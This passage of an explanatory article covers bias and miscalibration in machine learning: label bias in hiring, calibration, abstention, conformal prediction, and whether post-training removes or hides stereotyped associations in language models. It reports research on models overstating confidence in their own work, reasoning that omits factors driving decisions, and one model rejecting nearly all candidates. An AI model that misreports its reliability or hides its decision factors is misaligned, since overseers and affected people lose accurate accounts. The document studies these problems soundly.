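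Their proof shows that this can happen, but not how often. In a registry of heart patients, though, several methods meant to protect the groups a model does worst on did worse than ordinary training when the developers had no group labels. One of them, invariant risk minimisation, reached 89.9% accuracy in the worst group, against 93.3% for ordinary training. Gourabathina and colleagues propose finding the directions in a network's internal numbers where its mistakes cluster, and correcting the network slightly along only those directions. This raised worst-group accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on the heart patients and by 6.1 on a set of intensive-care records.

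### When the labels lean

All these methods treat the labels as correct. The invented hiring record already has 500 applicants from each group, yet a model trained on it still favours group A. Copying every group B applicant ten times would leave that group's acceptance rate at 40%.

An employer could balance the decisions instead, by giving more weight to the accepted Bs and the refused As until both groups have an acceptance rate of 50%. That is right only if the groups were equally qualified, which the record can't show. Even if they were, the correction may help the wrong people. Suppose 300 Bs deserved to be accepted, but the committee refused 100 of them because they had studied at an evening college. The remaining 400 Bs went to a day college, and the committee accepted the 200 who deserved it.

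Equalising the rates gives each accepted B a weight of 1.25 and each refused B 0.83. A model that knows the group and the type of college then predicts 60% for Bs from the day college and 0% for those from the evening college. With a cutoff of 50%, the employer accepts all 400 from the day college, including the 200 who did not deserve it, and still refuses the 100 from the evening college whom the committee had wronged. A separate cutoff for group B would not help those 100 either, because it changes how many Bs get in but not how they are ranked.

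Methods that concentrate on a model's errors can even make the bias worse. If a model gave one of those 100 applicants a good chance, its prediction would contradict the record, so the method would treat it as an error and push the model back towards the committee's view. Random mistakes in labels are less of a problem because they partly cancel out, as they did for the green digits, but the committee's mistakes are all in the same direction. Correcting them takes information from outside the record, such as how well rejected applicants did elsewhere.

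## Does the model's confidence give any warning?

A developer who can't remove a bias could still limit the harm if the model's confidence dropped in the cases it gets wrong. A hospital could send the doubtful X-rays to a doctor, and an employer could read the doubtful applications by hand. Most classifiers do assign a probability to their own answer, but it is often too high for the groups that a skewed training set serves badly.

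### Why confidence stays high

Training keeps raising a model's confidence even after the model gets every training example right, because the loss never quite reaches zero and more confidence in the correct labels still lowers it. Suppose a network gives each correct label a probability of 0.90, or log-odds of 2.2. The cross-entropy loss is then 0.105. Doubling all the log-odds would raise the probabilities to 0.988 and cut the loss to 0.012. Tripling them would cut it to 0.001.

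Mistakes on training examples limit a network's confidence, because a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. If the network got one training picture in 20 wrong and gave all its answers the same confidence, the loss would be lowest when that confidence was 95%. The invented hiring model stayed at 60% for the same reason. It had only one number per group, so it couldn't memorise individual applicants and kept making errors. Large networks can memorise their training examples, as the bird classifier that Sagawa and colleagues tested did. They then make no training errors that would limit their confidence.

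Confidence also doesn't reflect how much evidence supports an answer. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, then converts the scores into probabilities by comparing them with each other. With two labels, raw scores of 5 and 2 give the first label a probability of 95%, and so do scores of 1 and −2, because only the difference counts. Two low scores might mean that the picture resembles nothing in the training data, but the probabilities don't show whether the scores were low.

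A model's confidence may also fail to reflect how many examples it learned from. If an employer accepted 9 of 10 applicants from one college and 9,000 of 10,000 from another, a model that minimised its loss would predict 90% for both. A statistician would put the first college's long-run rate anywhere between about 56% and almost 100%, and the second's between 89.4% and 90.6%. Some methods do take the number of examples into account, but *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that they are less confident about minorities simply because the data contain fewer of them. If a system gives no answer when its confidence is low, minorities would go without an answer more often.

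In text, a reader has even less to go on. When a language model writes about the main industry of a famous port, it might give the word "fishing" a probability of 80%. For a village that hardly appears in the training data, it might give "fishing" 30% and "farming" 28%, with the rest spread over other words. In both cases the model draws one word and continues. The sentence about the village reads just as smoothly, because the model learned grammar from all its training text, not only from sentences about that village.

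A user can ask the model how sure it is, but the model generates that reply word by word, as it does any other answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express certainty, which may not match how often those people are right. This is a good reason to test a model's stated confidence before trusting or dismissing it.

### Calibration and its limits

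A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (|*B*ₘ|/*n*) |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|.

Here *B*ₘ is one bin, |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in it, *n* is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the average accuracy and confidence within the bin. An error of zero means average accuracy equals average confidence in every bin.

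However, "right" means only that an answer matches the label. A model trained on the invented committee's record could reject the wronged applicants from the evening college with 100% confidence and still have zero calibration error on new files from the same committee.

Developers normally test a model on examples set aside from the same collection as the training data. Barocas, Bradley and colleagues (2017) warned in *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* that such tests don't reveal when a sample fails to represent the population. If a hospital's archive has no pictures of dark skin, the test set has none either, so the calibration error doesn't measure how reliable the model's confidence is for patients with dark skin.

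A good calibration score can reflect how well a model has learned a stereotype. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) gave six open language models sentences such as "The lawyer stated that the legal case was won by him", and compared the probabilities of "him" and "her". They counted the version that human annotators had judged more biased as the correct answer. GPT-J-6B had the lowest calibration error, 0.076, and Gemma-2-9B the highest, 0.327. Sabir and colleagues treat the low figure as a strength of GPT-J. But a model is perfectly calibrated on this test when its confidence in the stereotyped pronoun matches how often the annotators would pick it, so a low error does not show that the model is fair.

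Equal calibration between groups doesn't rule out discrimination either, as Corbett-Davies and Goel warned. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five language models on rating how urgently emergency patients needed care. At each urgency rating, it compared the shares of women and men whom the hospital later admitted. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest difference was 1.3 percentage points, the joint lowest of the five models. Yet when the researchers changed only the patient's sex, the same model's ratings leaned in one direction by a ratio of 2.15, the strongest lean of the five. Both results can hold because the first test compares different patients who received the same rating, while the second compares the same patient described as a woman and as a man.

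The other weakness of calibration is that averages hide small groups. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, all with 90% confidence:

| | Cases | Confidence | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 950 | 90% | 874 | 92% |
| Minority | 50 | 90% | 26 | 52% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% |

The model's overall calibration error is zero, but its confidence is 38 points too high within the minority. The minority makes up 5% of the cases and 24% of the mistakes. Because every answer has the same confidence, no confidence cutoff can pick out those mistakes.

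Something similar may have happened in a medical test described in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026). Overall, the model was slightly underconfident. In most conditions it got every case right, with a confidence of 75% to 85%. When signs of moderate Alzheimer-type disease competed with signs of depression, its confidence still averaged 72.8%, but it was right only 44.4% of the time. There were only nine such trials, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

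A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to programs that estimate whether a language model's answer has some fault, such as an invented fact. If medicine is on the list, the estimates should match the real rate of faults across medical questions. In the example with 1,000 cases, multicalibration would raise the majority's confidence to 92% and cut the minority's to 52%, but only if someone had put the minority on the list and checked enough of the model's answers for that group to arrive at the 52% figure.

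### Declining to answer

The obvious use of a confidence score is to have the model answer only above some cutoff and leave the rest to a person. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, gave the first clear demonstration that this can widen the gap between groups. They trained ordinary models on five collections of data, each with a feature known to mislead models, then raised the cutoff step by step. Average accuracy improved on all five. Accuracy in the worst group did not:

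| Data | Task | Misleading feature | Worst-group accuracy as the model abstains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair in portraits | Sex | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Chest tube or other device | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
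| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Doctors often drain fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network trained on chest X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

On MultiNLI, letting the model abstain when it was less confident improved accuracy for every group, but not equally. When the model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. An operator who looked only at average accuracy would have seen the improvement and missed the widening gap.

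To explain why abstention did harm on the portraits, Jones and colleagues gave each answer a margin, which is the model's confidence, made positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstaining when confidence is low removes the answers with margins near zero. Suppose a well-served group's margins form a bell curve centred at 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and a badly served group's margins form the same curve centred at −0.5. If the model answers everything, it is right 93% of the time for the first group and 31% for the second. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 1, which on this scale is a probability of 88%, accuracy rises to 99% for the first group and falls to 18% for the second.

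When a model abstains from low-confidence answers, only its more confident ones remain, and for the badly served group most of those are wrong. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, abstention steadily raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily lowers it if it starts below. The worst group in the portraits started below 50%. Real margin distributions are often lopsided, so the theorem doesn't cover the mixed results on birds and X-rays.

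Abstention can still treat groups unevenly when their accuracies start above 50%. Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers at every cutoff but chose them without regard to group. The real models were substantially less accurate on the worst-performing group. Abstention worked much better on models given worst-group training, which had already brought the groups' accuracies closer together. In those models, every group's accuracy rose with the cutoff, though small gaps remained on the bird and X-ray datasets.

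*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested whether a better confidence score could warn users without retraining, using three ready-made models that match images with descriptions. The usual confidence score is the gap between a model's two highest raw scores. With a cutoff meant to let the models answer 80% of the bird pictures, they answered the least-answered group at a rate 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Putting the same bird on a different background changed the score, so it partly measured whether bird and background matched.

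When Sahoo and colleagues used the highest raw score by itself, which keeps the information that the comparison discards, the shortfall shrank to between 4 and 6 points. However, the overall error rate rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, a collection of 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same change instead raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one of the three models, it was no better than adding random noise to the usual score. A developer can't pick the right score without testing it on the groups in question.

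Low confidence can also harm small groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that when a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, letting it decline to decide uncertain cases can widen existing gaps. If a bank approved applications in seconds when its model was confident and sent the rest to a clerk, people in those groups would more often face a much longer wait. Whether that is better than a quick wrong answer depends on how good the clerk is and how much harm the delay does.

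### Sets of answers instead of one

A model can also signal uncertainty by giving several answers. Conformal prediction produces a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The developer takes labelled pictures not used in training and scores how badly the correct label fits each picture, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. Suppose 90% of these scores are 0.7 or lower. For a new picture, the program lists every label that scores at most 0.7. If "waterbird" has a probability of 60% and "landbird" 40%, both go on the list, and the user can see that the prediction is uncertain.

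The 90% is an average over all pictures. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, published in November, tested ordinary classifiers on the bird pictures. In one case the sets contained the correct label for 89% of all the test pictures but for only 51% of waterbirds on land. The arithmetic makes this easy to overlook. Waterbirds on land made up 2.5% of the pictures used to set the threshold. If the sets cover 51% of them, covering 91% of the other pictures is enough to bring the average to 90%. In general, the worst group's shortfall is

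0.90 − *F*_w(*q*) = (1 − π) [*F*_o(*q*) − *F*_w(*q*)].

Here *q* is the shared threshold, *F*_w(*q*) is the share of the worst group's pictures that the sets cover, *F*_o(*q*) is the share of the other pictures that they cover, and π is the worst group's share of all pictures. With π = 0.025 and a coverage difference of 0.40, the shortfall is 0.975 × 0.40, or 39 points. For the same difference in coverage, a smaller group can fall further below the target while the average stays the same.

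The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. If a picture has a land background, the program tests "waterbird" against the threshold for waterbirds on land, and "landbird" against the one for landbirds on land. The program needs to know the background but not the type of bird. This raised coverage of the worst group from 51% to 85% without any change to the model. The average over the four groups was close to the 90% target, and Octadion and colleagues attribute the worst group's remaining shortfall to chance, since the lowest of four noisy figures will usually be below their average.

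The choice of threshold mattered more than the training method. Coverage of the worst group varied by up to 36 points between training methods with one shared threshold, but by no more than 2.4 points with separate thresholds. Still, retraining could also close most of the gap. Refitting the last layer of the same network on balanced data gave 85% coverage with a single threshold. A threshold adds the other answer to the list but doesn't make the model's top answer any more accurate.

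When there are only two labels, a set containing both shows the user only that the model is unsure. In the case that went from 51% to 85%, the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28, so more than a quarter of those sets contained both. This does warn the user, but a person still has to choose between the labels. In an experiment cited by Octadion and colleagues, Cresswell and colleagues gave prediction sets to human decision-makers. Of the rules they tried, equal coverage produced the largest difference in outcomes between groups, because some groups got much larger sets.

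Using separate thresholds also requires knowing which group each example belongs to. Octadion and colleagues tried predicting the background, or the sex of the person in a portrait, from the network's internal numbers. In 30 of 34 combinations of model, data and training method, worst-group coverage stayed within two points of the result with true groups. One of the largest differences, 5 points, was for the ordinary model on the same bird pictures. The researchers advise against predicting a person's sex for individual decisions, because the program would attach a sensitive label to people who never disclosed it, and would sometimes get it wrong.

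The method can fail when there are many small groups. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, used answers from 4,591 American adults whom the Pew Research Center had asked in 2024 what effect they expected AI to have, on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative. They predicted each person's answer from 66 other survey items and divided people into 12 groups by ethnicity and education. With a shared threshold, their best model's sets contained the true answer 90.5% of the time, but the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points over 100 random divisions of the data.

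Separate thresholds widened the average gap to 14.7 points, although they helped the group with the lowest coverage, Black college graduates, whose average coverage rose from 86.7% to 92.5%. But some groups had very few people to set a threshold with. The smallest, a combined category of Asian and other college graduates, had 32 on average. With 32 people and a 90% target, the threshold is the third-highest figure in the group, so one unusual respondent can change it a lot.

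Rafe and Das then blended each group's threshold with the shared one, giving the group's own threshold a weight of *n*/(*n* + 50), where *n* is the number of people in the group. The smallest group's threshold got a weight of 0.39 and the largest group's 0.88. The gap fell to 13.3 points, almost the same as at the start. Much of that gap is due to chance, because coverage in groups this small varies a lot from one division of the data to the next. When Rafe and Das averaged each group's coverage over all 100 divisions before comparing the groups, the gap under the shared threshold was only 5.6 points. The sets were also not very informative, containing more than three of the five possible answers on average.

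### When a language model states its confidence

Most chatbot users don't see probabilities or prediction sets, but they can ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2025 and earlier for this percentage on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long found in people.

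Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty without changing the subject by having the models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also stated the chance that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, which the researchers could check against American life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. Models trained to reason at length did much better over the whole test, with an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. If a model's confidence changes too little with difficulty, it will probably be least accurate for groups whose cases are hard for the model, such as those with few training examples.

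Some newer models state their confidence fairly accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. It used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and picking one of four options at random and stating 25% confidence gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Claude was right somewhat more often than its stated confidence implied on all four types of question.

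Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by picking answers at random and stating 25% confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. The spread between models has persisted. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026) found all eight of its models overconfident on MMMU-Pro, a demanding test. The difference between stated confidence and accuracy was 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5, the best of them, and up to 59.6 points for others. A buyer may have trouble finding such figures because new benchmarks often rank models by accuracy alone, a practice that *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes.

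Confidence is least reliable on long or difficult work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models repair faults in software, then had the same models review the repairs and estimate the chance that they worked:

| Model | Average estimate | Repairs that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
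| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were nearly as high for failed repairs as for successful ones. Instructions to look for bugs lowered the estimates. For Gemini and Claude, the drop seemed larger for failed repairs, though with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it settled about 10% of the conjectures. Some of the gap arises because choosing problems with high estimates tends to pick out overestimates. Anyone who lets a model choose its own tasks will run into the same effect.

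Models can also state high confidence in wrong answers when the question is ordinary but the evidence is hard to find. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six companies answered questions after the researchers buried the relevant evidence. The models gave 167 wrong answers. They stated a confidence above 80 out of 100 for 72% of these, and below 50 for only 9%.

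A confidence figure that is too high may still be useful if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a developer finds that a model was right only 70% of the time when it stated 90%, they can show users 70% instead. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), this kind of correction reduced the calibration error of stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to no more than 0.032, so the raw figures were informative but on the wrong scale. However, a correction fitted to all users together can hide differences between groups, as any average can. In the example with 950 majority and 50 minority cases, it would leave every 90% unchanged.

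### Is stated confidence equally good for every group?

Researchers have compared models' stated confidence across languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that the quality of stated confidence varied more across eight languages than that of the model's internal probabilities or the agreement between its repeated answers.

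The differences are larger for languages with little text on the web. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared English with 16 African languages on translated exam questions, using seven open models. It measured how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. For the confidence the models stated, the figure was 71% in English and 54% in the African languages. For their internal probabilities, it was 82% and 60%. The models' stated confidence in the African languages was therefore almost useless for deciding which answers to trust.

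This may be partly because the questions were harder for the models in those languages, where accuracy was only half as high. The gap in internal confidence nearly vanished when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions to match accuracy, but most of it remained when he compared questions of equal difficulty in English. His data can't separate weak confidence from hard questions, but people who rely on the answers in Yoruba or Amharic face the same risk either way.

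He also calculated how much the gap limits a model that can decline to answer. The model could skip as many questions in an African language as it needed to keep its error rate no higher than in English, where it answered every question. Using its internal probabilities to decide which to skip, it could answer only 7.6% of the questions. If its confidence had ranked the same answers perfectly, it could have answered 51%. Rescaling the confidence scores separately for each language cut the calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions it could answer stayed the same because rescaling left the answers in the same order, with wrong ones still ranked near the top.

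When a task invites a stereotype, a model's higher stated confidence can go with lower accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a test in which six models judged an author's age from a piece of writing. Several of them treated an informal style as a sign of youth. For the Gemini and Grok models and GPT-4o, higher stated confidence went with fewer correct answers, so having a person review only the low-confidence answers would have missed the ones more likely to be wrong.

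Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, measured a model's confidence by how often it gave the same answer, instead of asking it for a percentage. They asked nine models 2,364 questions from the American medical licensing exam, ten times each. Ten identical answers counted as 100% confidence, and an even split between two answers counted as 50%. Then they added a sentence about the patient's sexual orientation or religion that was not meant to affect the correct answer.

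Describing the patient as homosexual lowered accuracy significantly in seven of the nine models, while "heterosexual" generally made less difference. Confidence also fell in most models, which gives some warning, but usually by less than accuracy. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, lost 7.2 points of accuracy and 5.5 points of confidence. GPT-4.1-mini lost 3.1 points of accuracy but only 0.1 points of confidence, so a hospital relying on its confidence would have had almost no warning that accuracy had dropped.

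The pattern also appeared when Testoni and Calixto removed the answer options and had three of the models write their own answers. In one case, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to cirrhosis of the liver. When the added sentence described the patient as homosexual, the model attributed the kidney failure to HIV, which nothing in the case suggested, and its confidence remained high.

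## Does later training remove learned associations or hide them?

After pre-training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, usually in two stages. First, the model learns to predict good answers that people or other models have written, just as it learned to predict web text. Then raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network, called a preference model, to predict which answer the raters will choose. The assistant writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

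Developers also use post-training to teach assistants not to endorse stereotypes, and assistants now rarely endorse them when asked directly. Either the associations they learned from web text are gone, or those associations still affect answers that nobody thought to check.

### What ratings can change

A preference model gives each answer a score *s*. Training fits the scores so that

P(raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂)).

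The difference between the scores is therefore the log-odds that a rater prefers the first answer. If raters chose a numbered list over an equally good paragraph 65.5% of the time, the difference would be 0.64.

Developers usually penalise the assistant for drifting too far from the model it started as. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best compromise between two possible answers is

new log-odds = old log-odds + (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / β.

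Suppose the model wrote lists half the time before. It would now write them 78% of the time with a β of 0.5 and 99.8% of the time with a β of 0.1, even though more than a third of the raters preferred the paragraph.

The formula also shows how an old association could survive. The ratings add to the old log-odds rather than replacing them, and they add nothing where raters have no preference. If raters marked down the sentence "women make bad managers" but never saw a question about who should run a management workshop, the model's old preference on that question would not change. Real networks use the same adjustable numbers for many questions, so training on one question can also change the answers to others, but only experiments can show how much.

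### Ratings have skews of their own

Ratings are training data, and they can be skewed like any other labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a public collection that many open preference models learn from. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

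The researchers then tested how four preference models trained on that collection responded to length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took answers to 100 questions and had a language model rewrite them to add more of it while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair of original and rewritten answers. The preference models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. On jargon and vagueness, however, the models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time.

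The ratings favoured jargon slightly, but the models had apparently learned to favour it strongly. The data seem to be at least partly responsible, because changing them helped. When the researchers added comparisons in which the answer with the unwanted feature lost, the models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose by 4.7 points for structure and 3.8 for flattery, because the models had not favoured those features more than people did, and the new examples overcorrected them.

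An assistant trained to score well with a preference model that favors vague, technical answers will tend to write them. Readers find such answers harder to check, so this bias in style can make other biases less noticeable.

### Passing one test and failing another

One standard test of bias describes two people and asks which of them did something, without giving any clue to the answer. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 this test in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, and 98% of the time it correctly replied that it lacked the information. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other assistants a less direct test, adapted from the Implicit Association Test. In the original, psychologists measure how quickly people sort words when, for example, women's names share a key with words about home or with words about work.

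Assistants don't press keys, so Bai and colleagues gave them a list of words such as "wedding" and "office" and told them to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that concern home) + (share of Ben's words that concern work) − 1.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and an even mixture scores 0. In one run with school subjects, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" after seven others, five of them sciences or mathematics. That gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another run, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, scoring the maximum of 1. When scores were averaged over the eight assistants, 19 of the 21 associations tested were statistically significant. Nearly all matched the stereotype, though the one for sexual orientation favoured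 gay people.

The associations also appeared in simple decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. When choosing between a Black and a White candidate, it more often recommended the Black candidate for secretary and the White candidate for executive. It was much less biased when the question concerned only one person. For example, when asked whether a female student should study science, it said yes 91% of the time.

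A one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7. But Bai and colleagues wrote the decisions to match the word lists, which makes such a link more likely. The model also saw only two names and two workshops, so it had little except the names to base its decision on. The test shows which way a model leans without other evidence, but a full résumé might outweigh that lean.

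### What post-training changed inside Llama 3

Testing whether post-training weakened these associations requires a copy of the model from before it. Meta released both versions of Llama 3, and Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared them in *Aligned but Blind*. In the direct test, they asked how far the model agreed that "black" goes with a word such as "revolver" and "white" with one such as "wallet". For the largest model they used, post-training reduced the share of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. In the indirect test, the model had to pair the words itself, so an unbiased one would match "black" with the negative word half the time. Post-training raised that share from 64.1% to 91.4%.

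"Black" and "white" are also colours, which affected the results. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the assistant's figure dropped to 38.5%, a lean in the opposite direction. When the prompt specified colours, the figure was 93.6%.

Sun and colleagues looked for the reason inside a smaller version of Llama 3. They copied the model's internal numbers for "black" and "white" from the pairing task and inserted them into the blank of another prompt, which asked whether the blank referred to a race or a colour. In the post-trained assistant, the inserted numbers shifted the answer towards "colour" by almost exactly as much as numbers from a prompt that specified colours. In the pre-trained version, they barely shifted it. The researchers conclude that post-training taught the model to avoid stereotypes when it represents race, but that an ambiguous prompt did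 not trigger this restraint.

An experiment supports the researchers' account. They trained the smaller assistant further on 431 examples in which an ambiguous "black" or "white" turned out to mean race. The share of its pairings that were biased fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, although the examples contained none of the pairing prompts.

Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. A critic could object that linking the colour black with a revolver expresses no view about Black people, and anyone who rejects the rule will find less racial bias in the results. The experiment still shows that the assistant's restraint depends on whether it recognises the subject, which is hard to explain if post-training removed the associations.

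### Does reasoning remove them?

Newer assistants often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) measured the length of that reasoning instead of examining the answer. They told a model to file men's names under "career" and women's names under "family", then gave it a single name, such as Steve. In half the trials they reversed the rule. The rule determines the right answer in both versions, so they should be equally easy.

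OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule contradicted the familiar association. The increase was significant in nine of ten tests, including one about flowers and insects, so the effect isn't specific to social groups. Three other models showed the same pattern in most tests. In the race and gender tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the rule matched the association. It often recognised the task, mentioning "IAT" (Implicit Association Test) in 16% of its reasoning, and refused about a fifth of the requests, mostly when the rule matched a stereotype.

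An answer with extra tokens can still be correct. A model might write more just to double-check an instruction that looks like a mistake, but it would look like one only to a model that had learned the association.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, found that reasoning can greatly reduce stereotyped answers. They gave four families of models the word test from Bai and colleagues on 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning:

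| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways. The Claude row is more informative because both figures come from Claude Opus 4.1, with "thinking" off and on. Turning thinking on doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever produced the 0.59 was still there when the model scored 0.18, and reasoning had only kept it out of the answers.

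Apsel and Jones also tested associations that no developer has a reason to discourage. For example, the neutral word "cause" often appears beside bad things, and the neutral word "restore" beside good things. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any of the four model families. Reasoning also had almost no effect on stereotypes about skin tone, which were tested with words like "dark" and "light". That fits the explanation from Sun and colleagues, since an assistant can take those words as ordinary descriptions of colour. Apsel and Jones caution that reasoning models may have become less biased in general or may only score lower on this kind of test.

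### Decisions about people

Tests with job applications are more relevant than word-pairing tests because they are closer to how people use assistants. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés from information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. With an otherwise bare prompt, like those used in earlier studies, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

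Then they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps vanished when the models reasoned first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that last test, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

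Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for key words and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They also found none when they examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name. A chain of thought, like a stated confidence, is text the model generates, and it may leave out factors that affected the decision.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) turned this into a general method. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if it systematically shifts the model's decisions and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Such a factor may still be legitimate.

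To test the first condition, they write two versions of each application that differ in one attribute and compare the decisions. Most pairs get the same decision twice, and McNemar's test ignores them. If the attribute doesn't matter, the remaining pairs should split about evenly between those where only the version with the attribute succeeds (*b* pairs) and those where only the other version does (*c* pairs). The test computes (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), which is large when the split is uneven. The effect size is (*b* − *c*) divided by the total number of pairs.

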